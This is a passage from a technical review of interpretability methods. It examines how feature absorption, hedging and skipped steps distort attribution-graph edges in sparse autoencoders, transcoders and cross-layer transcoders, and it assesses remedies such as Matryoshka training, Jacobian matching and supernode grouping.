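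The difference is large and is in the edges themselves, but the two dictionaries differ in more than their decoders. *Circuit Tracer Transcoders* (Hanna and Piotrowski) lists the CLT at about 98,000 latents for its first layer. The PLTs came from another team and may differ in width, sparsity and training data. The measure also leaves out inhibitory edges. The GPT-2 experiment controls for most of these factors but compares activity, not edges. Together, the two experiments are moderate evidence that CLTs shift influence towards early layers, but they don't show how much of that shift is wrong.

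### Two accounts of a memorised licence

The MIT licence, a standard text that programmers attach to free software, gives permission to "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" copies. Given this passage up to "and/or", Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with a probability close to 100%. Lange and colleagues traced this prediction with both dictionaries.

In the PLT graph, two groups of late latents combine. One promotes forms of "sell", such as "sold" and "selling". The other fires on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs, including "edit", "build" and "install". The verb latents get their input from the verbs in the list and from latents for software and legal text. The "sell" latents get theirs from latents for "and/or" and the licence context, with some direct edges from the licence's words. The researchers interpret this as general grammar plus a small memorised correction.

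The CLT graph also has a "sell" latent and one that fires on exactly the commas in this list. But both get most of their input from latents in layers 0 and 1 that either identify single tokens or fire on almost everything. The researchers found no counterpart to the present-tense-verb latents. An analyst with only this graph would conclude that the model had memorised the text and used no general grammar.

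To check whether the PLT's verb latents were general, the researchers had a language model write 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 controls. The latents fired at the expected place in 11 of the 20 lists and in none of the controls. Steering the latents to −0.7 times their strength changed the licence prediction from "sell" to "selling". The latents also fired on a made-up licence, where the same steering shifted the predictions to words like "publishing" and "printing".

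Lange and colleagues address the objection that the CLT has merely absorbed the verb step into a latent for the licence. They think this would be defensible only if the verb latents were specific to the licence. Those latents also fire on unrelated lists and affect the output there, so a graph without them omits a general step that the model seems to use. The same reasoning applies to absorption as defined here, because "starts with S" is also a general feature, and the graph for "short" is misleading because it omits that feature.

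But the case doesn't establish which fault removed the verb step. The search the researchers describe covered the CLT's graph for the licence prompt, and such a graph lists only active latents. The CLT might have a verb latent that works on other lists but is silent here. Running the CLT on the 20 test lists would help to separate the explanations:

| Explanation | On other verb lists | On the licence |
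|---|---|---|
| Absorption | A general verb latent fires. | The verb latent is silent, and a latent specific to the licence writes its direction. |
| Skipped step | No late verb latent fires. | Early latents write the verb direction straight to later layers. |
| Hedging | No verb latent fires. | Error nodes supply most of the verb direction, and related latents a little of it. |

A skipped step fits the reported graph best, since most of the input comes from the first two layers, but the evidence is thin.

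The PLT could also be wrong. Lange and colleagues admit that the model may store the licence as a shallow lookup table, in which case the CLT would be right and the intermediate step in the PLT's graph would be an artefact. The steering results don't settle this. Subtracting a direction that promotes present-tense verbs makes those verbs less likely however the model computed them. That supports the verb latents' outgoing edges, but the two graphs disagree mainly about what happens earlier. The made-up licence shows that the model can continue a list it has not memorised, but the model may continue a memorised list differently. A stronger test would remove the verb information from an earlier layer and see whether the model still predicted "sell".

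The PLT latents may also have gaps, since they missed nine of the 20 lists. Other latents may cover those lists, as splitting or absorption would predict, or the prompts may have been poor examples.

One reader of the write-up found the layer comparison convincing but thought the licence case might show only that the CLT had missed one intermediate latent. The researchers replied that this was their point, because they expect the training loss to cause such omissions regularly, and that they were working on more cases. In another reply, they said that CLTs fail on memorised sequences for reasons they could not yet explain, so a licence may be an unusually hard test.

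### Changing only the width

The most direct test of absorption and hedging would change only a transcoder's width and compare the edges on the same prompts. A search found no such study, though one may exist. The closest studies vary width but compare something other than edges. Ameisen and colleagues, for example, compared how general the latents were in the test with twelve prompts that end in "during".

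Two studies compared the decoders of SAEs with different widths. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* compared them for a model trained on chemical structures. In early layers, more than 80% of the smaller SAE's latents had a match in the larger one with a cosine similarity above 0.9. Elsewhere in the model, between 55% and 65% had such a match.

A high match rate is weak evidence that edges are accurate. Absorption doesn't change the parent's decoder, so the parent latent would match perfectly across widths even if it had stopped firing on hundreds of words in the wider SAE. Hedging does change decoders, but a latent that contains 0.2 of a missing feature still has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the clean version. The similarity falls below 0.9 only when that amount exceeds 0.48, and by then a false edge is almost half the size of a correct one.

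Li also trained narrower SAEs, with 2,048 latents and 25 active at a time, and expressed their decoders as combinations of the wide SAE's. Of the decoders that could be fitted, 85.5% needed two or more wide latents. The figure was similar, 87.8%, between two wide SAEs with different seeds, so the result for the narrower SAEs need not reflect splitting, in which each broad latent becomes several specific ones. A study of width would therefore need several seeds at each width to avoid mistaking ordinary variation between runs for an effect of width.

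Ameisen and colleagues changed both the width and the sparsity penalty in their CLTs for Haiku. A controlled study would have to avoid changing both at once. A TopK transcoder would help because it fixes the number of active latents. Li's theorem holds for dictionaries of different widths, so the study could use the same reconstruction score to compare their graphs. If hedging is the main problem, weak edges from related latents should shrink as the dictionary grows, and so should the error edges that cancel them. If absorption is the main problem, full-strength edges should move from general latents to specific ones while the total input to each target stays the same.

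## Attempts to reduce the distortion

If sparsity pressure causes absorption and a shortage of latents causes hedging, relieving those pressures should reduce both faults. Researchers have tried to do this by changing how they train dictionaries. They have also grouped latents to simplify finished graphs. None of the studies below measured whether individual edges became more accurate, so the effect on edges has to be worked out from the edge formula.

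### Matryoshka training

Changing the width can't solve both problems, since narrow dictionaries hedge and wide ones absorb. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several SAEs at once, each contained in the next like Russian dolls. For several values of m, the first m latents must reconstruct the activation without the others:

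L(x) = Σ ‖x − x̂_m‖² + αL_aux, summed over the prefix sizes m

Here x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents, and L_aux is a standard extra term that keeps latents from becoming permanently inactive. A transcoder would target the MLP's output instead of x.

To see why this discourages absorption, suppose that the parent latent, "starts with S", is in the first prefix and the child latent, "short", is only in the full dictionary. In the first prefix, only the parent can write the letter direction on the word "short". If the parent loses a fraction δ of its activation there, the squared error of the first prefix rises from 1 to 1 + δ². With a separate L1 penalty on each of the two levels, absorption also lowers the total penalty by 2λδ. The net change in loss, δ² − 2λδ, is lowest at δ = λ. If λ is 0.1, the parent therefore keeps 90% of its activation instead of dropping to zero.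 Its edge to a target that reads the letter would be 0.9, and the child's edge would be 0.1.

This protection requires a prefix that contains the parent's latent but not the child's. In the largest SAE that Bussmann and colleagues trained, the prefixes had 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. More than half of the latents appear only in the longest prefix, and absorption could still occur between a parent and child that are both in this group. Drawing prefix lengths at random for each batch would separate most pairs, but fixed lengths did slightly better in the researchers' tests.

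In a toy model with a tree of features, an ordinary SAE showed absorption and a Matryoshka SAE did not. The same contrast appeared in a small language model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one that fired on female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, "Lily" had its own latent, and the general one no longer fired on it. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had a specific latent for "Lily", but its general latent still fired on the word.

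They then compared SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

| | Matryoshka | Ordinary BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

This result is strong evidence for the diagnosis, because a change aimed at absorption cut absorption to about a tenth at the same sparsity. The small loss in reconstruction is also expected, because keeping the parent's latent active beside the child's leaves fewer of the 40 active latents for other features. In a graph, error nodes would account for slightly more of the activations. Training also took about 50% longer.

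Matryoshka SAEs may not help with every kind of feature. Shi and colleagues point out that the researcher chooses the hierarchy that the nested levels impose, and that Matryoshka SAEs showed no advantage on models of board games, where the true features are known. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't guarantee that the same latents recur across training runs or sparsity levels, so graphs from different seeds could still differ.

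These results come from SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues trained Matryoshka transcoders on their language model with known neurons, with three seeds per setting. The transcoders matched the neurons better than SAEs did in every configuration, but that comparison doesn't show whether nesting helps.

### Balancing the two faults

A small inner prefix is a narrow dictionary, so it should hedge. If the first prefix has a snow latent but the skiing latent comes later, the snow latent can lower the inner error by writing some of the skiing direction. Chanin and colleagues therefore describe Matryoshka training as a trade of absorption for hedging. Their balanced version gives each level its own weight:

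L(a) = Σ β_m (‖a − â_m‖² + λS_m) + αL_aux, summed over the prefix sizes m

S_m is the sparsity penalty on the first m latents. When every β_m is 1, this is ordinary Matryoshka training. When only the full dictionary has a nonzero weight, it is an ordinary SAE. (In the earlier hedging examples, β was the amount of skiing in the snow decoder. Here that amount is called r.)

Absorption adds a negative amount of the child feature to the parent's encoder and hedging adds a positive amount, so the two cancel with the right weight.

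Chanin and colleagues tested the balanced loss on a parent feature present in 25% of inputs and three child features, each present in 15% of the parent's inputs. The SAE had four latents and one inner level, which contained only the parent's latent. With no weight on the inner level, the SAE showed absorption. When only the inner level's loss trained the parent's latent, that latent showed hedging. At β = 0.25, the encoder and decoder were nearly perfect. However, they started training from the correct solution, so the experiment shows that the balanced loss roughly preserves that solution. It doesn't show that training from random weights would find it.

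Even if the errors from absorption and hedging cancel in the encoder, outgoing edges can still be wrong, because they depend on the decoder. Hedging mixes some of the child feature into the parent's decoder, and absorption leaves that decoder unchanged, so it can't offset the mixing.

The size of the remaining error can be derived for snow and skiing. Suppose that the inner level contains only the snow latent, that skiing appears in 20% of snow texts and never without snow, and that the snow latent has activation 1 when snow appears alone. Let s be its activation when skiing is present too. The skiing latent writes whatever is then missing from the full output. Blending adds an error of r² on texts with snow alone, at both levels. On skiing texts the inner level's error is (1 − s)² + (1 − sr)². If the encoder is balanced, so that s = 1, the total loss is lowest when

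r = 0.2β / (0.8(1 + β) + 0.2β)

At β = 0.25 this gives r = 0.05, and the encoder is balanced if λ is about 0.018. The table uses that λ throughout and shows the edges on a text about snow and skiing. "Snowfall" reads only the snow direction, and "ski resort" reads only the skiing direction. The second column shows the edge from an earlier skiing source to the snow latent.

| Dictionary | Skiing source → snow latent | Snow → "snowfall" | Skiing → "snowfall" | Snow → "ski resort" | Skiing → "ski resort" |
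|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ordinary (β = 0) | no node | no node | 1 | no node | 1 |
| Balanced (β = 0.25) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Matryoshka (β = 1) | 0.09 | 1.09 | −0.09 | 0.13 | 0.87 |

Balancing restores the snow latent's correct incoming edges and the edge that absorption had moved to the skiing latent. It leaves a false edge of 0.05 from snow to "ski resort", compared with 0.2 when the dictionary has no skiing latent. Ordinary Matryoshka training also fixes most of the absorption, but it makes skiing appear to inhibit "snowfall" slightly, because the skiing latent corrects for a snow latent that fires too strongly. The same arithmetic applies to transcoders, although no one seems to have checked it on a trained one.

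A single weight can't balance hedging against absorption for every child. A common child strongly affects the inner decoder, so hedging outweighs absorption, while a rare child has little effect, so absorption outweighs hedging. When Chanin and colleagues gave three children probabilities of 2%, 20% and 50%, the best single weight was about 0.17, but the parent's latent still showed slight absorption for the rarest child and slight hedging for the most common one. They suggest learning a separate weight for each latent, which matters for real hierarchies because the words that start with S, for example, range from very common to very rare.

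They also trained balanced SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with prefixes of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents and an average of 40 active latents. The full dictionary had a weight of 1, and each smaller prefix had the weight of the next larger one times a constant multiplier. With a multiplier of 0.75, the smallest prefix had a weight of 0.75⁴, or about 0.32. They trained ten seeds for each multiplier.

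A multiplier near 0.75 did better than either extreme on three kinds of test: classifying text with few latents, avoiding feature splitting, and removing one concept without disturbing others. Absorption stayed low. Higher multipliers did better on a test of removing spurious correlations, although it should measure much the same thing as the test of removing one concept. The researchers could not explain the disagreement. The sweep didn't measure hedging directly, but reducing the weight of the inner levels helped on most measures, which is moderate evidence that hedging in those levels does harm.

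### What Gemma Scope 2 makes testable

In December 2025, Google released a large set of dictionaries for its Gemma 3 models, including transcoders and CLTs. Google trained them with a version of the Matryoshka loss. The technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), reports no absorption rates and no measure of hedging for any of these dictionaries. It lists whether Matryoshka SAEs help with feature splitting as an open problem.

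The paper compares graphs on only one prompt, "The National Data Authority (N". On the 1-billion-parameter model, a CLT needed fewer latents than per-layer transcoders to account for the same fraction of influence. Adding a linear skip connection reduced the number further for both. Smaller graphs are easier to read, but this result doesn't show that the edges are correct, because absorption and skipped steps also make graphs smaller.

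The main value of the release is in the comparisons it allows:

| Dictionary | Models and layers | Widths | Target L0 | Extra seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoders | All five model sizes, every layer | 16,000 and 256,000 | 10 and 100 | No |
| Transcoders | All five model sizes, four layers each | 16,000, 64,000 and 256,000 | 10, 50 and 150 | For one setting |
| CLTs | The two smallest models, every layer | 256,000 and 512,000 | 50 and 150 | For one setting |

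A researcher could use the first row to trace the same prompt with narrow and wide transcoders at the same target L0. This controlled test of width is missing from the literature. The extra CLT seeds could show how much two complete graphs differ when only the seed changes. The extra transcoder seeds cover only four layers of each model, so a researcher can't build complete graphs from them.

The release limits these tests in two ways. First, it has no matching transcoders trained without the nested loss, so the tests can't isolate the effect of Matryoshka training. Second, McDougall and colleagues initialised their multi-layer dictionaries from single-layer ones, starting with the earliest layers and skipping later latents that resembled those already chosen. If influence in a CLT graph is concentrated in early layers, this initialisation could be part of the reason.

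*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that feature splitting and absorption don't appear by default in the Gemma 3 transcoders it studies. This evidence is indirect. The paper makes the claim in passing, and its main experiments look for latents whose weights match a neuron's. A latent could pass that test even if it failed to fire on some inputs that activate the neuron. In one layer of the 4-billion-parameter model, the matching latents fired only about a third as often as the neuron. Absorption would cause this, but so would a threshold that removes the neuron's weak activations.

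The same paper tested whether wider dictionaries help. Its TopK transcoders had between 32,000 and about a million latents, with 64 active at a time and two seeds per width. As width increased, the number of latents that appeared with both seeds rose only from 9,800 to 22,000, and their share of all activations fell from 30% to 14%. Wider dictionaries may hedge less, but most of the latents they add depend on the training run, so those latents' edges would too.

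### Matching the MLP's response

Matryoshka training changes what groups of latents must reconstruct. Olah proposed changing the transcoder's target as well, so that it has to match how the MLP's output responds to small changes in the input. The extra penalty is the squared difference between the two Jacobians:

‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

Calculating a full Jacobian for every input would be very expensive. Multiplying both Jacobians by a random vector v and comparing the results gives an estimate that is correct on average, up to a constant, and cheap to compute:

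‖J_MLP v − J_TC v‖²

In the absolute-value experiment, this penalty removed the latent that had memorised the repeated data point. The latents for the three numbers in that point were still slightly rotated, so their encoders were not entirely clean. The result, which covers only the toy model, supports Olah's diagnosis that the transcoder found the wrong mechanism because the ordinary loss does not measure how the output responds to changes in the input.

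Would the penalty also prevent absorption? On "short", suppose again that the MLP turns the letter direction p into p′ and the word direction c into c′. Its Jacobian, restricted to those directions, is p′pᵀ + c′cᵀ. In a partly absorbed transcoder, both latents are active, and their contributions add up to

p′(p − δc)ᵀ + (c′ + δp′)cᵀ = p′pᵀ + c′cᵀ

This equals the MLP's Jacobian for every δ below 1, so the penalty is zero. At δ = 1, the parent latent switches off and the penalty jumps to 2. Training could therefore take δ to 0.99 and keep nearly all the savings from absorption. The parent latent would have a node again, with a correct incoming edge from the letter source, but its edge to a target that reads the letter would be only 0.01, so pruning would probably delete that edge.

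Olah describes a similar way to cheat, in which latents have large weights but such negative biases that they are barely active. These latents affect the Jacobian while adding little to the sparsity penalty. He suggests, but didn't test, an additional penalty on the product of each active latent's encoder and decoder lengths. For the absorbed pair, the sum of these products is 2 at δ = 0 and approaches 2.83 as δ approaches 1, so the extra term would discourage near-complete absorption.

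Jacobian matching should help more directly with hedging. In the original model, the snow source has no effect on the skiing direction, so a snow latent with an amount r of skiing in its decoder adds r² to the penalty on every snow text. If skiing appears in 20% of snow texts and μ is the weight of the penalty, the best value of r is 0.2/(1 + μ). Setting μ to 1 would halve the false edge from 0.2 to 0.1. But the skiing feature would still have no latent, and the error node would supply more of the input to "ski resort".

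A perfect match to the Jacobian may not be desirable, though, because the transcoder would also copy interference. Olah expects models to spread features over several neurons that also represent other features. If one feature is spread over ten neurons, the Jacobian should have one large component for that feature and nine small interference components for whatever else those neurons do.

Existing transcoders are far from having that problem. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 between the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP. Almost all of this similarity came from latents that closely matched single neurons, and the remaining latents alone reached only about 0.05.

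The paper describes a different way to keep a transcoder close to the model, which is to start each encoder near the direction of an MLP neuron instead of a random direction. After training, 92% of latents still had an encoder similar to some neuron's, compared with 11% after random initialisation. Training also reached the same loss faster and left fewer dead latents. Starting from neurons ties more edges to units that exist in the model, but a neuron can respond to several unrelated features, so the labels on those edges may be no more accurate.

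### Charging a CLT for every decoder

The XOR study proposed a remedy for skipped steps. Under the usual CLT penalty, a latent that writes to each of N layers with strength 1 is penalized by only √N. Summing the lengths of the latent's separate decoder vectors instead would raise the penalty to N. The study described this as the most promising next experiment but had not trained a CLT with it.

One practitioner tried it on CLTs for Qwen 3 and saw little change in how L0 was spread across layers. The decoder lengths varied more, which made it harder to choose the constant inside the tanh. The practitioner described these results briefly and informally, without publishing numbers, and measured activity rather than edges.

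The tanh could explain the disappointing result. Suppose an input to the XOR model makes the whole expression true and every active latent has activation 1. One shortcut latent can then write the two intermediate values in the first layer and the answer in the second, with decoder lengths of √2 and 1. The table compares this latent with two more faithful alternatives, first without the tanh and then with it, using a constant of 1.

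| Active latents | Usual cost | Cost with separate lengths | Usual cost with tanh | Separate lengths with tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shortcut latent | 1.73 | 2.41 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| One latent per layer | 2.41 | 2.41 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| One latent per neuron | 3 | 3 | 2.28 | 2.28 |

Without the tanh, using separate lengths removes the shortcut's advantage over one latent per layer. With the tanh, the shortcut still has a much smaller penalty than either alternative, because its penalty has nearly levelled off. Applying the tanh to each decoder separately would raise the shortcut's penalty to 1.65 and remove the advantage again. One latent per neuron would still have the largest penalty, so training would continue to favour memorising the first step. Absorption within a layer would also remain, since one decoder vector can contain both the parent's and the child's directions.

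The researchers proposed other untested changes. One is to let each latent write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer model, a limit of five layers would reduce the number of decoder matrices from about 3,200 to 400. A single latent could no longer skip most of the model, but it could still skip a step within its five layers. Another is to penalise large differences in L0 between layers, though that might create unnecessary latents in layers that do little.

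Preliminary evidence suggests that cross-layer decoders are a reasonable target for reducing the distortion. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found that, in two public CLTs, the more a latent relied on its decoders for later layers, the less it resembled any neuron. The correlation ranged from −0.59 to −0.93 across layers and models. But a latent that correctly combines neurons from several layers would also resemble no single neuron, so the correlation doesn't show that latents relying on later-layer decoders have incorrect edges.

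### Grouping latents when reading a graph

Analysts can also leave the dictionary unchanged and group related latents into supernodes. Doing this by hand can take an experienced analyst about two hours per prompt. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, automated the grouping for Gemma 2 2B with a public CLT.

1. A language model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five related prompts, called probes, that vary those concepts.
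2. The method runs the probes and records where each latent in the graph fires most strongly.
3. Fixed rules assign the latent a role. It may detect one word, detect several related words, respond to a relation across the whole prompt, or promote a word that comes next.
4. The rules name the latent after the relevant word, and latents with the same role and name form a supernode.

The probes can correct misleading labels. On the original prompt, one latent seemed to respond to "is". Across the probes it fired on "is", "the" and "as", usually just before "capital", so the method named it "Say (capital)".

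For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the method placed 458 of 1,182 latents into eight supernodes. A published graph made by hand has 21 latents in five supernodes. The automatic graph had a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53, compared with 0.70 and 0.30 for the manual graph. However, the automatic graph includes far more latents, which raises both scores whether or not the groups are correct.

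Interventions are a better test. Birardi and Paulo suppressed the supernodes for one state and amplified those for another, then checked whether the model named the second state's capital. This worked for 72.8% of state pairs, compared with 0.7% when they used random latents from the same layers and 4.2% when they used latents chosen only for their influence in the graph. On other tasks, the success rate was 77.8% for book authors but only 18.9% for painters' first names.

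This is good evidence that many of the groups have the effects their names suggest, but weaker evidence about the path between them. A swap counted as a success if any combination of the city, state and capital groups worked, after a search for the best strength. Amplifying latents that promote "Austin" can change the answer without showing how the model normally reaches its answer.

Grouping latents into a supernode can repair some wrong edges but not others, as an example made from the earlier cases shows. A supernode's edge is the sum of its members' edges. When four latents on "short" share the letter direction equally, each has an edge of 0.25 to T, which reads the letter, and none has an edge from the letter source L. Grouping them gives an edge of 1 to T but still none from L. In another graph, a hedged snow latent has a false edge of 0.2 to "ski resort", and any supernode containing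 that latent includes the 0.2 in its sum.

| Edge | Ideal graph | Before grouping | After grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter latents → T | 1 | Four edges of 0.25 | 1 |
| L → letter latents | 1 | None | None |
| Snow → "ski resort" | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Grouping recombines the four outgoing edges if pruning hasn't already removed them. It can't restore the edge from L, because four zeros sum to zero. It also can't separate the blended snow latent, because the latent enters the group as a whole.

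Even the first repair depends on how the analyst chooses the groups. The probe-prompting rules name a content latent after the word it fires on most strongly, so they would probably label the four latents "short". A latent for "snake" that had also absorbed the letter S would go into another group, and the analyst would miss the shared rule about words starting with S. Grouping latents by the directions they write could put "short" and "snake" together, but it could also group the hedged snow and mountain latents from the earlier example and add up their false edges to "ski resort".
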